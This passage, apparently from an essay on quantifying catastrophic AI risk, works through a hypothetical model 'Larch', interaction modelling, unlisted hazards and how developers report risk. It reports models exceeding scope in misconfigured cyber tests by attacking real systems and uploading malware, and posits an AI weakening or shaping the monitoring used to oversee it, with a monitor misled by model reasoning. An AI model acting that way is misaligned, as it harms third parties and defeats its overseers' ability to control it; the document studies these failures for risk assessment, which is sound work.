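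Interaction also affects severity. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, the expected number of attackers is one, whether the copies decide independently or all make the same choice. Independent copies would almost never produce an attack by 100 agents, but copies that all make the same choice would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an attack by 1,000. A risk estimate based on tests of single agents would miss that possibility.

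### What each method can supply

An interaction matrix is a simple way to begin looking for such effects. The analyst lists the hazards down the side as causes and across the top as effects, then asks what each would do to the others. For Larch, it might look like this:

| If this happens | Effect on pathogen risk | Effect on power-grid risk | Effect on security-control risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen attack | – | Fewer staff available for repairs | Fewer staff available to check Larch |
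| Power-grid attack | Hospitals close, so more people die | – | Some security systems lose power |
| Larch weakens monitoring | Both safeguards fail more often | Both safeguards fail more often | Later tampering is harder to detect |

The matrix makes the analyst consider every pair of hazards in both directions, but it provides no probabilities and cannot show effects that require three hazards at once. It should also include effects that reduce risk. For example, a failed pathogen attack might prompt the developer to improve monitoring for all three hazards.

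A Bayesian network can turn such entries into probabilities. For Larch, the analyst would draw arrows from "monitoring undermined" to the safeguards for the other hazards and enter the 2% and the 50%. The analyst could then calculate how much a repair would reduce the total. Touzet and colleagues point out that the arrows are a strong assumption that may be hard to validate. An ordinary Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop, such as weaker monitoring leading to more misuse, which overloads staff and weakens monitoring further. The analyst can avoid this limit by giving each month its own set of nodes, but must then estimate more probabilities.

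Copulas describe how variables move together, without any claim about causes. A copula is a function $C$ that joins the separate distributions of two variables into one:

$$P(X \le x \text{ and } Y \le y) = C\big(P(X \le x),\ P(Y \le y)\big).$$

The analyst can estimate each distribution separately and then choose a copula to link them. Suppose two of Larch's hazards each have a 1% yearly chance of producing a dangerous event. If they are independent, the chance of both events in the same year is 1 in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, a commonly used copula based on the normal distribution gives about 13 in 10,000. With the same correlation, a copula based on Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which makes extreme events more likely to coincide, gives about 29 in 10,000. Choosing between these copulas would require data on rare events that Larch's developer doesn't have.

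A copula also leaves the probability of each separate event unchanged, so it can model how often the two events coincide but not the doubling in Larch's pathogen and power-grid risks. The analyst would first have to work out the effect of damaged monitoring and include it in the separate probabilities.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe interactions without assigning probabilities. Nancy Leveson developed it for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what controls each part and what information comes back to the controller. For each control action, such as closing an account, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the action is missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons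 why the action might go wrong in those ways.

For Larch, the diagram might show that staff use monitoring reports to decide how much access to give it, and that Larch helps write those reports. Larch could then influence the information staff use to control it, even if the reporting software works correctly. Testing each component separately would probably not reveal this.

STPA identifies the loop but not how likely it is to cause harm, and Karim and colleagues criticise it for not estimating residual risk. In their own method, the analyst can multiply the benefits of separate controls only if they act independently, and must otherwise model them together.

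Touzet and colleagues draw on Leveson's work to argue that analysts cannot simply add the failure probabilities of separate parts. Each of Larch's figures must first include the effects of the other hazards. The analyst can use STPA to find those effects and a Bayesian network to calculate them, but the probabilities would still come mostly from judgement.

### Reactors that share a site

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. They had traditionally assessed one reactor at a time, although many sites have several. The tsunami was a common cause that disabled equipment at several reactors, but the accidents at those reactors then made each other worse. Higo and Miura (2026), in *Sequential Uncertainty Modeling for Unfolding Phenomena (SUM-UP) method*, describe how debris from an explosion damaged portable equipment,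 radiation interrupted outdoor work, and several reactors needed the same resources at once.

The Nuclear Energy Agency concluded in *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* that simultaneous accidents can strain shared systems and emergency resources. The International Atomic Energy Agency later published *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023), which gives a method for assessing several reactors together.

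Higo and Miura apply the chain rule to interactions, multiplying the probability of a cause by the probability of its consequence given that cause. For an explosion that damages a water line at another reactor, the analyst estimates the second probability by comparing the likely force of the debris with the force the line can withstand. Larch's 2% and 50% have the same structure. But engineers can calculate the path of debris from physics, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model might weaken its own monitoring.

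Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, report how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed a site with two nearly identical reactors. They note that adding the reactors' separate risks overstates the total, because an accident that damages both is counted twice. But if the separate assessments ignore the harm one reactor can do to another, as happened at Fukushima, the figures being added are too low.

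The team sorted possible links between the reactors into eight categories, including shared equipment, identical components, physical closeness and common staff or procedures. It began with events that could affect both reactors, such as earthquakes and loss of outside power, and examined the other links only for those events. There were too few records of failures affecting both reactors to estimate most links directly, so the team used standard coupling factors. It assumed a factor of 0.2 for most common-cause failures, meaning a 20% chance that the failure also affects the second reactor. It assumed a factor of 1 for some very large groups of components.

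Suppose a combination of failures that damages one reactor's core has a yearly probability of 1 in a million and always starts with an event that affects both reactors. If the second reactor's chance of core damage were an independent 1 in 10,000, both cores would be damaged about once in 10 billion years. With a coupling factor of 0.2, meaning a 20% chance that the second core is damaged when the first is, this would happen about once in 5 million years, or 2,000 times as often. Almost all of the estimated risk to both reactors therefore comes from the assumed coupling factor.

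*Multi-unit Level 2 probabilistic safety assessment* describes Fukushima as the only accident to have involved several reactors at one site. Nuclear analysts therefore also have little data on interactions, but they know which reactors share a switchyard or a water supply. Larch's developer would first have to find out what its safeguards and models share.

### Choosing which interactions to keep

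As the number of hazards grows, there are soon too many possible interactions for anyone to estimate. With three hazards, there are six possible effects of one hazard on another, and with ten there are 90. Those ten also form 1,013 groups of two or more, any of which might have a combined effect. An expert panel that spent 15 minutes on each group would need more than 250 hours.

Cooper and Kuritzky reduced the work by keeping only the combinations of failures, usually a few hundred, that made up 95% of each reactor's risk from each type of starting event. Higo and Miura likewise advise against detailed study of interactions that contribute little. For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest using minimal cut sets to decide what to quantify first. Monitoring failure appears in cut sets for all three of Larch's hazards, so anything that could damage monitoring deserves early attention.

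The developer can also calculate an upper bound before asking for a detailed estimate. For an interaction that weakens safeguards, the developer assumes that the first event makes all the safeguards fail, and multiplies the chance of that event by the chance of a dangerous event from the second hazard. If damage to the monitoring has a 2% chance and a pathogen attempt has a 1% chance, the bound is 2 in 10,000 and the interaction needs closer study. If the first event has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the bound is 0.01 in 10,000. This method assumes that the first event does not also make dangerous attempts more common.

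Small terms can still add up. If the developer drops 80 interactions, each bounded at 0.01 in 10,000, it may leave out as much as 0.8 in 10,000, more than a quarter of Larch's original total. It should add these bounds to the estimate or report them beside it. Looking only at pairs of hazards can also miss a serious combination. Weak automatic monitoring may do little harm while staff read conversations themselves, and staff may safely stop reading while the automatic monitoring works, but if both happen, the conversations are left without effective monitoring.

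Sometimes the developer can remove an interaction more easily than it can estimate its effect. If barring Larch from working on the monitoring software cut the yearly chance of damage from 2% to 0.2%, the total would fall from about 5 to 3.2 in 10,000. Even if both safeguards always failed once the monitoring was damaged, instead of the estimated 50% of the time, the total would be only about 3.4 in 10,000.

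## Allowing for hazards nobody has listed

Larch's yearly total ranged from 3 to 30 in 10,000, depending on how often its safeguards fail together, but every estimate covered the same three hazards. A developer that adds up only the risks from the hazards on its list gives every other route to catastrophe a probability of zero. This is the completeness problem, and better estimates for the listed hazards can't solve it.

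An unlisted hazard is one that the analysis has not identified, although somebody may know about it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer write in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that petroleum companies often class a risk as "unknown" if the organisation did not expect it, even if an employee did. Outside reviewers can find some of these hazards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes one, the speed-up in AI research before full automation. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes another, misalignment that spreads while a company is using its models. Only Anthropic had explicitly discussed that possibility, in its report on Claude Mythos. A developer can add the hazards that reviewers name to its analysis, but it still needs an allowance for those that nobody names.

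### Anthropic's claim that its list is sufficient

Claim 7 of Anthropic's August 2026 report is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. This claim is the basis for treating the risk from unlisted pathways, $R_{\text{other}}$, as small. Anthropic argues that it searched carefully for ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found eight pathways. For each one, it argues either that the harm is unlikely or that it would detect and mitigate the problem in time.

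thezvi considers the list useful and necessary but denies that ruling out eight pathways rules out everything else. The eight would be good evidence about other pathways, he argues, only if they were a "held out test set". In machine learning, this means data that developers keep out of training, because a model can do well on its training data and still fail on anything new. Anthropic knew about the eight pathways when it planned its defences, so its success against them may not carry over to one it did not foresee.

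Suppose Larch's developer designs safeguards for eight pathways and finds that they work against all eight. This is only weak evidence that they would work against a ninth. The result would be more informative if the designers had never seen the eight pathways. Even then, and even if the eight were a random sample of all pathways, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that its safeguards fail against at most 31% of them. The developer could run a small version of this test by having one team list pathways and hide half of them from the people who design the safeguards.

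The best reply to thezvi is that some evidence concerns the model itself and so applies to any pathway. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. A model without such goals or abilities would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by any pathway that requires them. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that Larch has dangerous goals, the chance that it causes a catastrophe in pursuit of them is at most 1 in 100,000, even if the list of pathways is incomplete.

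Anthropic found that these general points gave significant reassurance about most of the salient pathways but were not sufficient on their own. They also don't cover misuse or honest mistakes. In the August 2026 report, misalignment counts as "severe" only if it could contribute to a listed pathway, so the claim that severe misalignment is rare does not cover tendencies that are dangerous only through an unlisted pathway. thezvi thinks the definition should be more general. Under a broader definition, the evidence about goals and abilities could directly support a small $R_{\text{other}}$, but Anthropic would have to argue that severe misalignment, so defined, is rare.

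### What earlier lists and tests missed

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had been applied by mistake, which turned off both the blocking of suspicious traffic and the logging that might have revealed the failure.

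Anthropic had already listed the hazard but had not foreseen the gap in the safeguard. In its February 2026 report, it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic later acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though the model may have missed some cases. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. But it also concluded that the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us" had increased, and raised its February risk rating.

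A gap like this belongs in the estimate for a listed hazard. Suppose a tenth of the people seeking help with a pathogen reach Larch through a channel without monitoring. Refusal training still fails against 10% of them, and nothing else stops those who get through. The joint failure rate rises from 1% to

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.019,$$

which nearly doubles the pathogen risk, from 1 to 1.9 in 10,000 a year.

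The incidents in Anthropic's cyber evaluations also involved a missing barrier. Claude models were instructed to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and told that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they attacked real systems. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

Anthropic's later review found three of these incidents, some of which had gone undetected for about three months. The review missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as severe. This wider search is fairly good evidence against more incidents of the same kind, but it was not designed to find harms that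 did not involve the internet.

Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. It had seen milder forms of both and did not consider them new types of failure. But it had never tested models on a cyber exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within its scope. It acknowledged that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents and that other gaps probably remained.

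The table shows what was unforeseen in each case. It also includes the laboratory troubleshooting test on which AI matched top virologists earlier than most forecasters expected, as an example where only the timing was unforeseen.

| Event | Was the hazard known? | Was the safeguard gap foreseen? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off for contractors | Yes | No | Undetected for about eleven months |
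| Three cyber test incidents | Yes, in milder forms | No | Some undetected for about three months |
| Fourth cyber test incident | Yes, in milder forms | No | Undetected for about seven months |
| AI matches virologists on a test | Yes | No gap involved | Years earlier than most forecasters expected |

None of these events involved a wholly new hazard. They are evidence that developers overlook things, mostly gaps in safeguards. A developer that raised its estimates of safeguard failure rates because of these events and also counted them as unlisted hazards would count the same problem twice.

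### A multiplier from past surprises

The simplest allowance uses the share of past serious incidents that came by unlisted routes. If that share is $u$ and catastrophes follow the same pattern, the listed hazards make up $1-u$ of the total risk, so

$$R_{\text{total}} = \frac{R_{\text{listed}}}{1-u}.$$

If a quarter of past incidents came by unlisted routes, Larch's 3 in 10,000 is three-quarters of the total risk, which is therefore 4 in 10,000. This adjustment is very uncertain when there are few incidents. If two of only eight incidents came by unlisted routes, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 65%, so Larch's total could be anywhere from 3.1 to 8.6 in 10,000.

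Incidents may also be a poor guide to catastrophes. Developers usually look for known problems, so they may not record incidents that arise in other ways. One wrong setting can cause a minor incident, but a catastrophe usually requires several failures. Past records can also overstate the risk, because developers can fix the gaps they find, though a new model may create others.

The multiplier has another weakness, which matters more for Larch. Using it means assuming that safeguards work as well against unlisted hazards as against those they were designed for. Larch's three hazards together have a 3% chance per year of producing a dangerous event, and the safeguards fail to stop 1% of such events. The table shows the total if unlisted hazards cause various shares of all dangerous events and the safeguards work less well against them.

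| Safeguard failure rate for unlisted events | One-tenth unlisted | One-quarter unlisted | One-half unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 6.3 in 10,000 | 13 in 10,000 | 33 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 36 in 10,000 | 103 in 10,000 | 303 in 10,000 |

If a quarter of hazards are unlisted, raising the safeguards' failure rate from 1% to 10% adds more to the total risk than all three listed hazards together. A developer could learn something about that rate from the test with hidden pathways.

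### Statistical estimates and expert judgement

Statisticians have a method for estimating how often the next observation will belong to a category that nobody has seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War, while working on codebreaking. The Good-Turing estimate is

$$P(\text{next observation is of a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a developer has recorded 20 incidents, and five types have occurred once each, there is about a 25% chance that the next incident will be of a new type.

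The result depends on how the analyst defines a type. If the four incidents in Anthropic's cyber evaluations all count as one type, "models attack real systems during a misconfigured test", no type has occurred only once and the estimate is zero. If each model's behaviour is a separate type, all four types have occurred only once and the estimate is 100%. The method also assumes that incidents are independent and come from a stable process, but the same outside partner built all four evaluations, and developers keep changing their models.

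A type of incident that has never occurred may still be on the developer's list. For example, nobody has used Larch to cause an epidemic, but the list has a row for that hazard. The Good-Turing estimate can therefore exceed the share of future incidents whose type is not on the list, and it does not measure how many of those incidents will be catastrophic.

The developer could instead ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe by any route not on the list. If they put this catch-all at 2 in 10,000 a year, Larch's total is 5 in 10,000. Experts can take account of things that past incidents do not reflect, such as a new ability that other models lack. However, people tend to underestimate what a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how likely each was.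 When the researchers left several major causes off the list, estimates for "all other problems" rose much less than they should have.

Larch's developer could reduce this error by asking the experts to suggest missing hazards before they see its list. It should also tell them whether the catch-all includes unknown gaps in the safeguards for listed hazards. If it has already allowed for flaws in the whole argument, part of the catch-all may duplicate that allowance.

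### Safety margins and limits on use

Engineers often allow for surprises with a safety margin. For example, a bridge that should carry 10 tonnes might be designed to hold 20. If the limit for Larch were 5 in 10,000 a year, a margin of two would require the listed risk to be at most 2.5 in 10,000, and Larch would fail at 3. Fixing the margin in advance makes it harder for the developer to choose whichever allowance lets the model pass. But bridge engineers can base their margins on records of loads and failures, while a margin for frontier AI would depend largely on judgement.

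Some limits on use reduce risk without anyone having to identify the hazard. Suppose the developer first releases Larch to 5% of its intended users for three months. If an unlisted hazard carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 for a year of normal use, and the risk is proportional to use, the trial carries one-eightieth of that risk. The trial might also reveal common problems before the full release. The trial would do little about hazards that don't depend on the number of users, such as theft of Larch's weights or mistakes Larch makes while working inside the company. Restrictions on Larch's tools and internet access could help with some of those.

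Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the four test incidents even though nobody had anticipated how the models would behave. But the isolation was missing and nobody noticed. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Developers can also monitor for unknown hazards. thezvi objects that Anthropic excludes steps in which a model uses no tools, on the theory that they can't be dangerous. He would instead check a small random sample of all output and flag anything the monitor can't explain. Random checks would reveal common oddities sooner than rare ones and could miss deliberate deception. Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, but the monitors missed it because the model's written reasoning led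 them to treat the real internet as a simulation.

### Whether a developer needs a number for the remainder

Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the five frameworks stated an acceptable level of residual risk or described a process for estimating probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, published the essay in a series that represents only the named authors' views.

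Collman and colleagues argue that these frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. The companies identify particular dangers, set out safeguards against them and treat all other dangers as negligible. In its March 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic acknowledged potential risks from highly persuasive models but excluded them from its commitments because nobody understood the ability well enough. Yet the same policy called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat model represented substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that such a case must cover all unevaluated threats together.

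They also warn that gaps matter more when something searches for them. In cybersecurity, they write, protecting 99% of the places an attacker could strike may stop only 1% of attacks, because attackers look for the other 1%. A multiplier from past accidents would understate this effect if people or AI systems learned to look for weaknesses the developer had missed.

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish a number for the remaining risk, even if it is a guess, and revise it as they learn more. They point out that NASA frequently publishes estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt. They suspect that AI companies avoid such figures because an honest total would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. Anthropic has since added a term for unlisted pathways but describes its size only in words.

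A developer could reply that it does not always need a precise figure for the unlisted risk, because it can calculate how large that risk would have to be to change the decision. If the limit for Larch is 50 in 10,000 and the worst-case total for the listed hazards is 30, the unlisted risk would have to exceed 20 before Larch failed. The developer can then judge whether that much unlisted risk is plausible, which may be easier than estimating it exactly. If the limit is 4 and the listed total is 3, an unlisted risk of just over 1 reverses the decision, so the developer needs a much better estimate or stricter limits on use. Keeping an older model in service may also involve unlisted hazards, so refusing every release with an unquantified unlisted risk would not remove the problem.

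This reply is weaker when the limit concerns expected harm. Collman and colleagues note that even a deadly bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, whereas leading AI developers discuss scenarios as extreme as human extinction. An unlisted hazard with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million of killing all eight billion people would raise the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.0001 in 10,000. But it would add 80 expected deaths a year, compared with about 1.1 from Larch's pathogen hazard. A developer that limits expected harm therefore needs to show how severe an unlisted harm could be as well as how unlikely it is.

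## Reporting the estimate and its uncertainty

Larch's developer has calculated several totals, including 3 in 10,000 a year if its safeguards fail independently and 30 in 10,000 if they always fail together. An executive who must approve the release may read only a summary, so the developer must decide whether to state the risk there as a number, a range or a word such as "low". Anthropic has described the risk in words since its first report of this kind in 2025.

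### Anthropic's ratings, October 2025 to November 2026

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because it described the risk as they saw it and did not argue that the risk was within a limit set in advance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the rating, that the models "do not pose a significant risk", but this phrase, like the rating, is undefined.

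Anthropic then published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview in April. The table includes the ratings from both and the company's later ratings of misalignment risk.

| Date | Main models | Rating | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" | First rating |
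| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | No real change |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Greater ability and more autonomous use |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low" | Anthropic described the rating as unchanged |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" | Cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | "Low" | Weaker support for some claims, same conclusion |

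Anthropic also changed which harms it was rating. Its February rating covered contributions to later catastrophes, including some that began with a model's honest mistakes. Its April rating covered contributions to later "significantly harmful outcomes", a broader category, but excluded honest mistakes. The two ratings are therefore not strictly comparable.

In its company-wide report of February 2026, Anthropic also rated the risk from three other dangers: automated research ("very low"), the production of known types of chemical and biological weapons ("very low but not negligible"), and the production of novel ones ("low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"). It defined catastrophic risk loosely, as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence. It also quantified one phrase, saying that a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe could mean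 a rise of 50% or more. Without a starting figure, that percentage gives little indication of the size of the risk. A 50% rise adds 0.5 in 10,000 if the starting risk is 1 in 10,000, and 500 in 10,000 if it is 1 in 10.

"Low" seems to have had two meanings. The February report describes the risks as "low for each of our priority threat models" below a table with three "very low" ratings, so "low" there must include "very low". The same reading fits the June system card, where Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low" two months after calling it "very low". But in August the company treated a move from "very low" to "low" as an increase, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributed to the cybersecurity incidents.

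Readers can therefore disagree about whether a rating has changed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for automated research "stays at" low, although the February table has "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also gives Anthropic's August assessment as low. The risk rose if "low" is a separate band above "very low", but it may have stayed the same if "low" is a ceiling. Anthropic did clearly report that it was less confident than before in an assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in ability (quoted in Axios).

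In August Anthropic also raised its February rating of the risk from known types of weapons, though to no higher than "low" according to ai.rud.is. It had since found that its classifiers were not running on contractors' traffic. This gap had existed since May 2025, so only the company's knowledge of the February risk had changed. The February misalignment rating had a similar weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces one of the four incidents to an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. The company had not yet found that incident when it rated the model the next month.

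For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic listed only what had changed since its earlier argument. It accepted that the model's stronger covert capabilities weakened some of the claims, but said it had more than enough support for its conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with the "low" rating and likes the format, but fears it will encourage Anthropic to dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. Fixed numerical bands would make this drift easier to spot. If the initial risk were 3 in 10,000 and each new model added 2 in 10,000, the fourth new model would take the total past a ceiling of 10 in 10,000, even though no single step looked important.

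### Threshold decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI mainly publishes decisions about thresholds. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model has "High" capability in a field if it could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. The company then judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI classified the model as Critical in September (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

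Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels. The company's 2026 framework requires a judgement on residual risk, which is also a yes or a no, even if staff estimate the size of the risk in reaching it.

Threshold decisions have a practical advantage because each can trigger a specific response, such as tighter security, whereas a rating of "low" has no obvious consequence unless the developer has attached one. But a threshold usually concerns what a model could do without safeguards, so readers can't infer the remaining risk from it. Larch's developer could truthfully announce that Larch had "High" capability in biology and sufficient safeguards, whether it believed the remaining risk was 3 or 30 in 10,000. Another company might consider the safeguards sufficient only at the lower figure.

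### How differently people read the same words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, thought the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80% (Kent, *Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

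The misunderstandings can be even larger for rare harms. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, told some heart patients that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect of their medicine, and told others that it affected 0.04% of patients. On average, those who saw the word estimated their risk at 18%, while those who saw the number estimated it at 2.1%. Patients given the number still overestimated the risk, but by much less.

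People's existing beliefs also affect how they interpret probability words. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton found that people assigned higher probabilities to the same word when it described an event they thought was common. Somebody who already expects an AI catastrophe may therefore read "low" as a larger number than a sceptic would.

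A published scale of probability terms does little unless readers see the range beside each term. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing the standard terms of American intelligence reports. Readers' interpretations matched the intended range 32% of the time without the scale and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after each term. A link to the full scale, or a box that appeared when readers pointed at the term, did not help much. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found a similar benefit in 24 countries for reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Readers who saw only words chose probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and numerical ranges reduced this error.

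### Scales with numbers attached

The IPCC and the American intelligence agencies both define their terms.

| IPCC term | Probability | American intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
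| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", but an IPCC author would call it "unlikely". The IPCC's terms for improbable events set only an upper limit, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely", whereas the intelligence agencies' terms cover separate ranges. If Anthropic had used either convention, readers would know what range of probabilities it meant by "low".

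Both organisations report the strength of the evidence separately from the likelihood. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts and studies as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, which they do not treat as probabilities, although confidence in a safety case is treated as one. American analysts base their confidence on the quality of their sources and reasoning. Their directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse "high confidence" with "high probability".

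For Larch, the developer might have high confidence that monitoring misses about 10% of the attackers tested, but low confidence that the yearly chance of a dangerous pathogen attempt is 1%. Reporting these confidence levels separately would show an executive which part of the total estimate is least reliable.

AI developers can't simply copy either scale, because most catastrophic risks would fall into the lowest band. Larch's 3 in 10,000 and the limit of 1 in 10 million in Buhl and colleagues' example are both "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, although the first is 3,000 times the second. Civil aviation has terms for such small probabilities. A failure is "remote" if its chance per flight hour is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, "extremely remote" if it is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, and "extremely improbable" if it is smaller still. A developer could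 define similar bands for yearly risk, even if it could rarely justify using the lowest.

### Numbers, ranges and distributions

A single number is easy to compare with a limit, but the developer has to say what it represents. In the simulation of Larch's pathogen pathway, the median was 1 in 10,000 and the average was 2.4 in 10,000. A decision based on expected harm over the coming year should use the average.

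An interval also matters when the estimate is close to a threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not speed up the company's AI research by a factor of 2, the level at which stricter rules would apply. thezvi replied with an estimate of 1.88 for another internal model, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Reported alone, 1.88 could mislead readers into concluding that the model was below the threshold, because the interval extends well past 2 and 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data gave 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in an update to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

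The developer must also explain where its interval comes from. In the simulation, the pathogen risk fell between about 0.1 and 9 in 10,000 with 90% probability. The range of 3 to 30 in 10,000 for Larch's total comes from using different assumptions about shared failures, and it does not have a 90% chance of containing the true risk.

With a full distribution, a decision-maker can calculate the chance of exceeding any limit. If the simulation is right, there is about a 30% chance that the pathogen risk is above 2 in 10,000 and a 4% chance that it is above 10 in 10,000. The distribution also helps an executive who could delay the release and pay for more research, because a wide distribution means that research might change the decision. But the curve can look more scientific than its inputs, which for Larch are four judgements whose errors are assumed to be unrelated.

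Bounds require fewer assumptions. Larch's worst-case total of 30 in 10,000 holds however the safeguards' failures are linked, but it is too high to show that Larch meets a limit of 10 in 10,000.

None of these formats shows how good the inputs are. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed recording a number's unit, its spread, an assessment of its reliability and its "pedigree", meaning how researchers produced it. If two of Larch's inputs were both 10% with the same range, a short note on pedigree would show that one came from 5,000 tests and the other from a conversation between two engineers.

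In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) report five experiments on 5,780 people. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and the effect came mostly from verbal statements, such as saying that the true figure might be higher or lower. Numerical ranges reduced trust very little. The experiments concerned facts such as unemployment figures, so the result may not hold for a developer's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

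### The case for refusing a number

A developer that has no data on the main inputs may do better not to give a number. Readers tend to remember a figure and forget the conditions attached to it, as happened with the summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*. With a number, staff may also be tempted to adjust the inputs until the total falls below the limit, which is harder to notice in a calculation with dozens of judgements than in a plain argument. Verbal judgement may work well enough. thezvi describes Anthropic's assessments under its policy as "a function of vibes" but thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

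A company that releases a model has already judged that the risk is small enough. If it would refuse to release Larch at a risk of 1 in 10 but accepts the present risk, it has a rough ceiling in mind. Writing that ceiling down lets others challenge it. If the company only calls the risk "low", readers will supply their own numbers.

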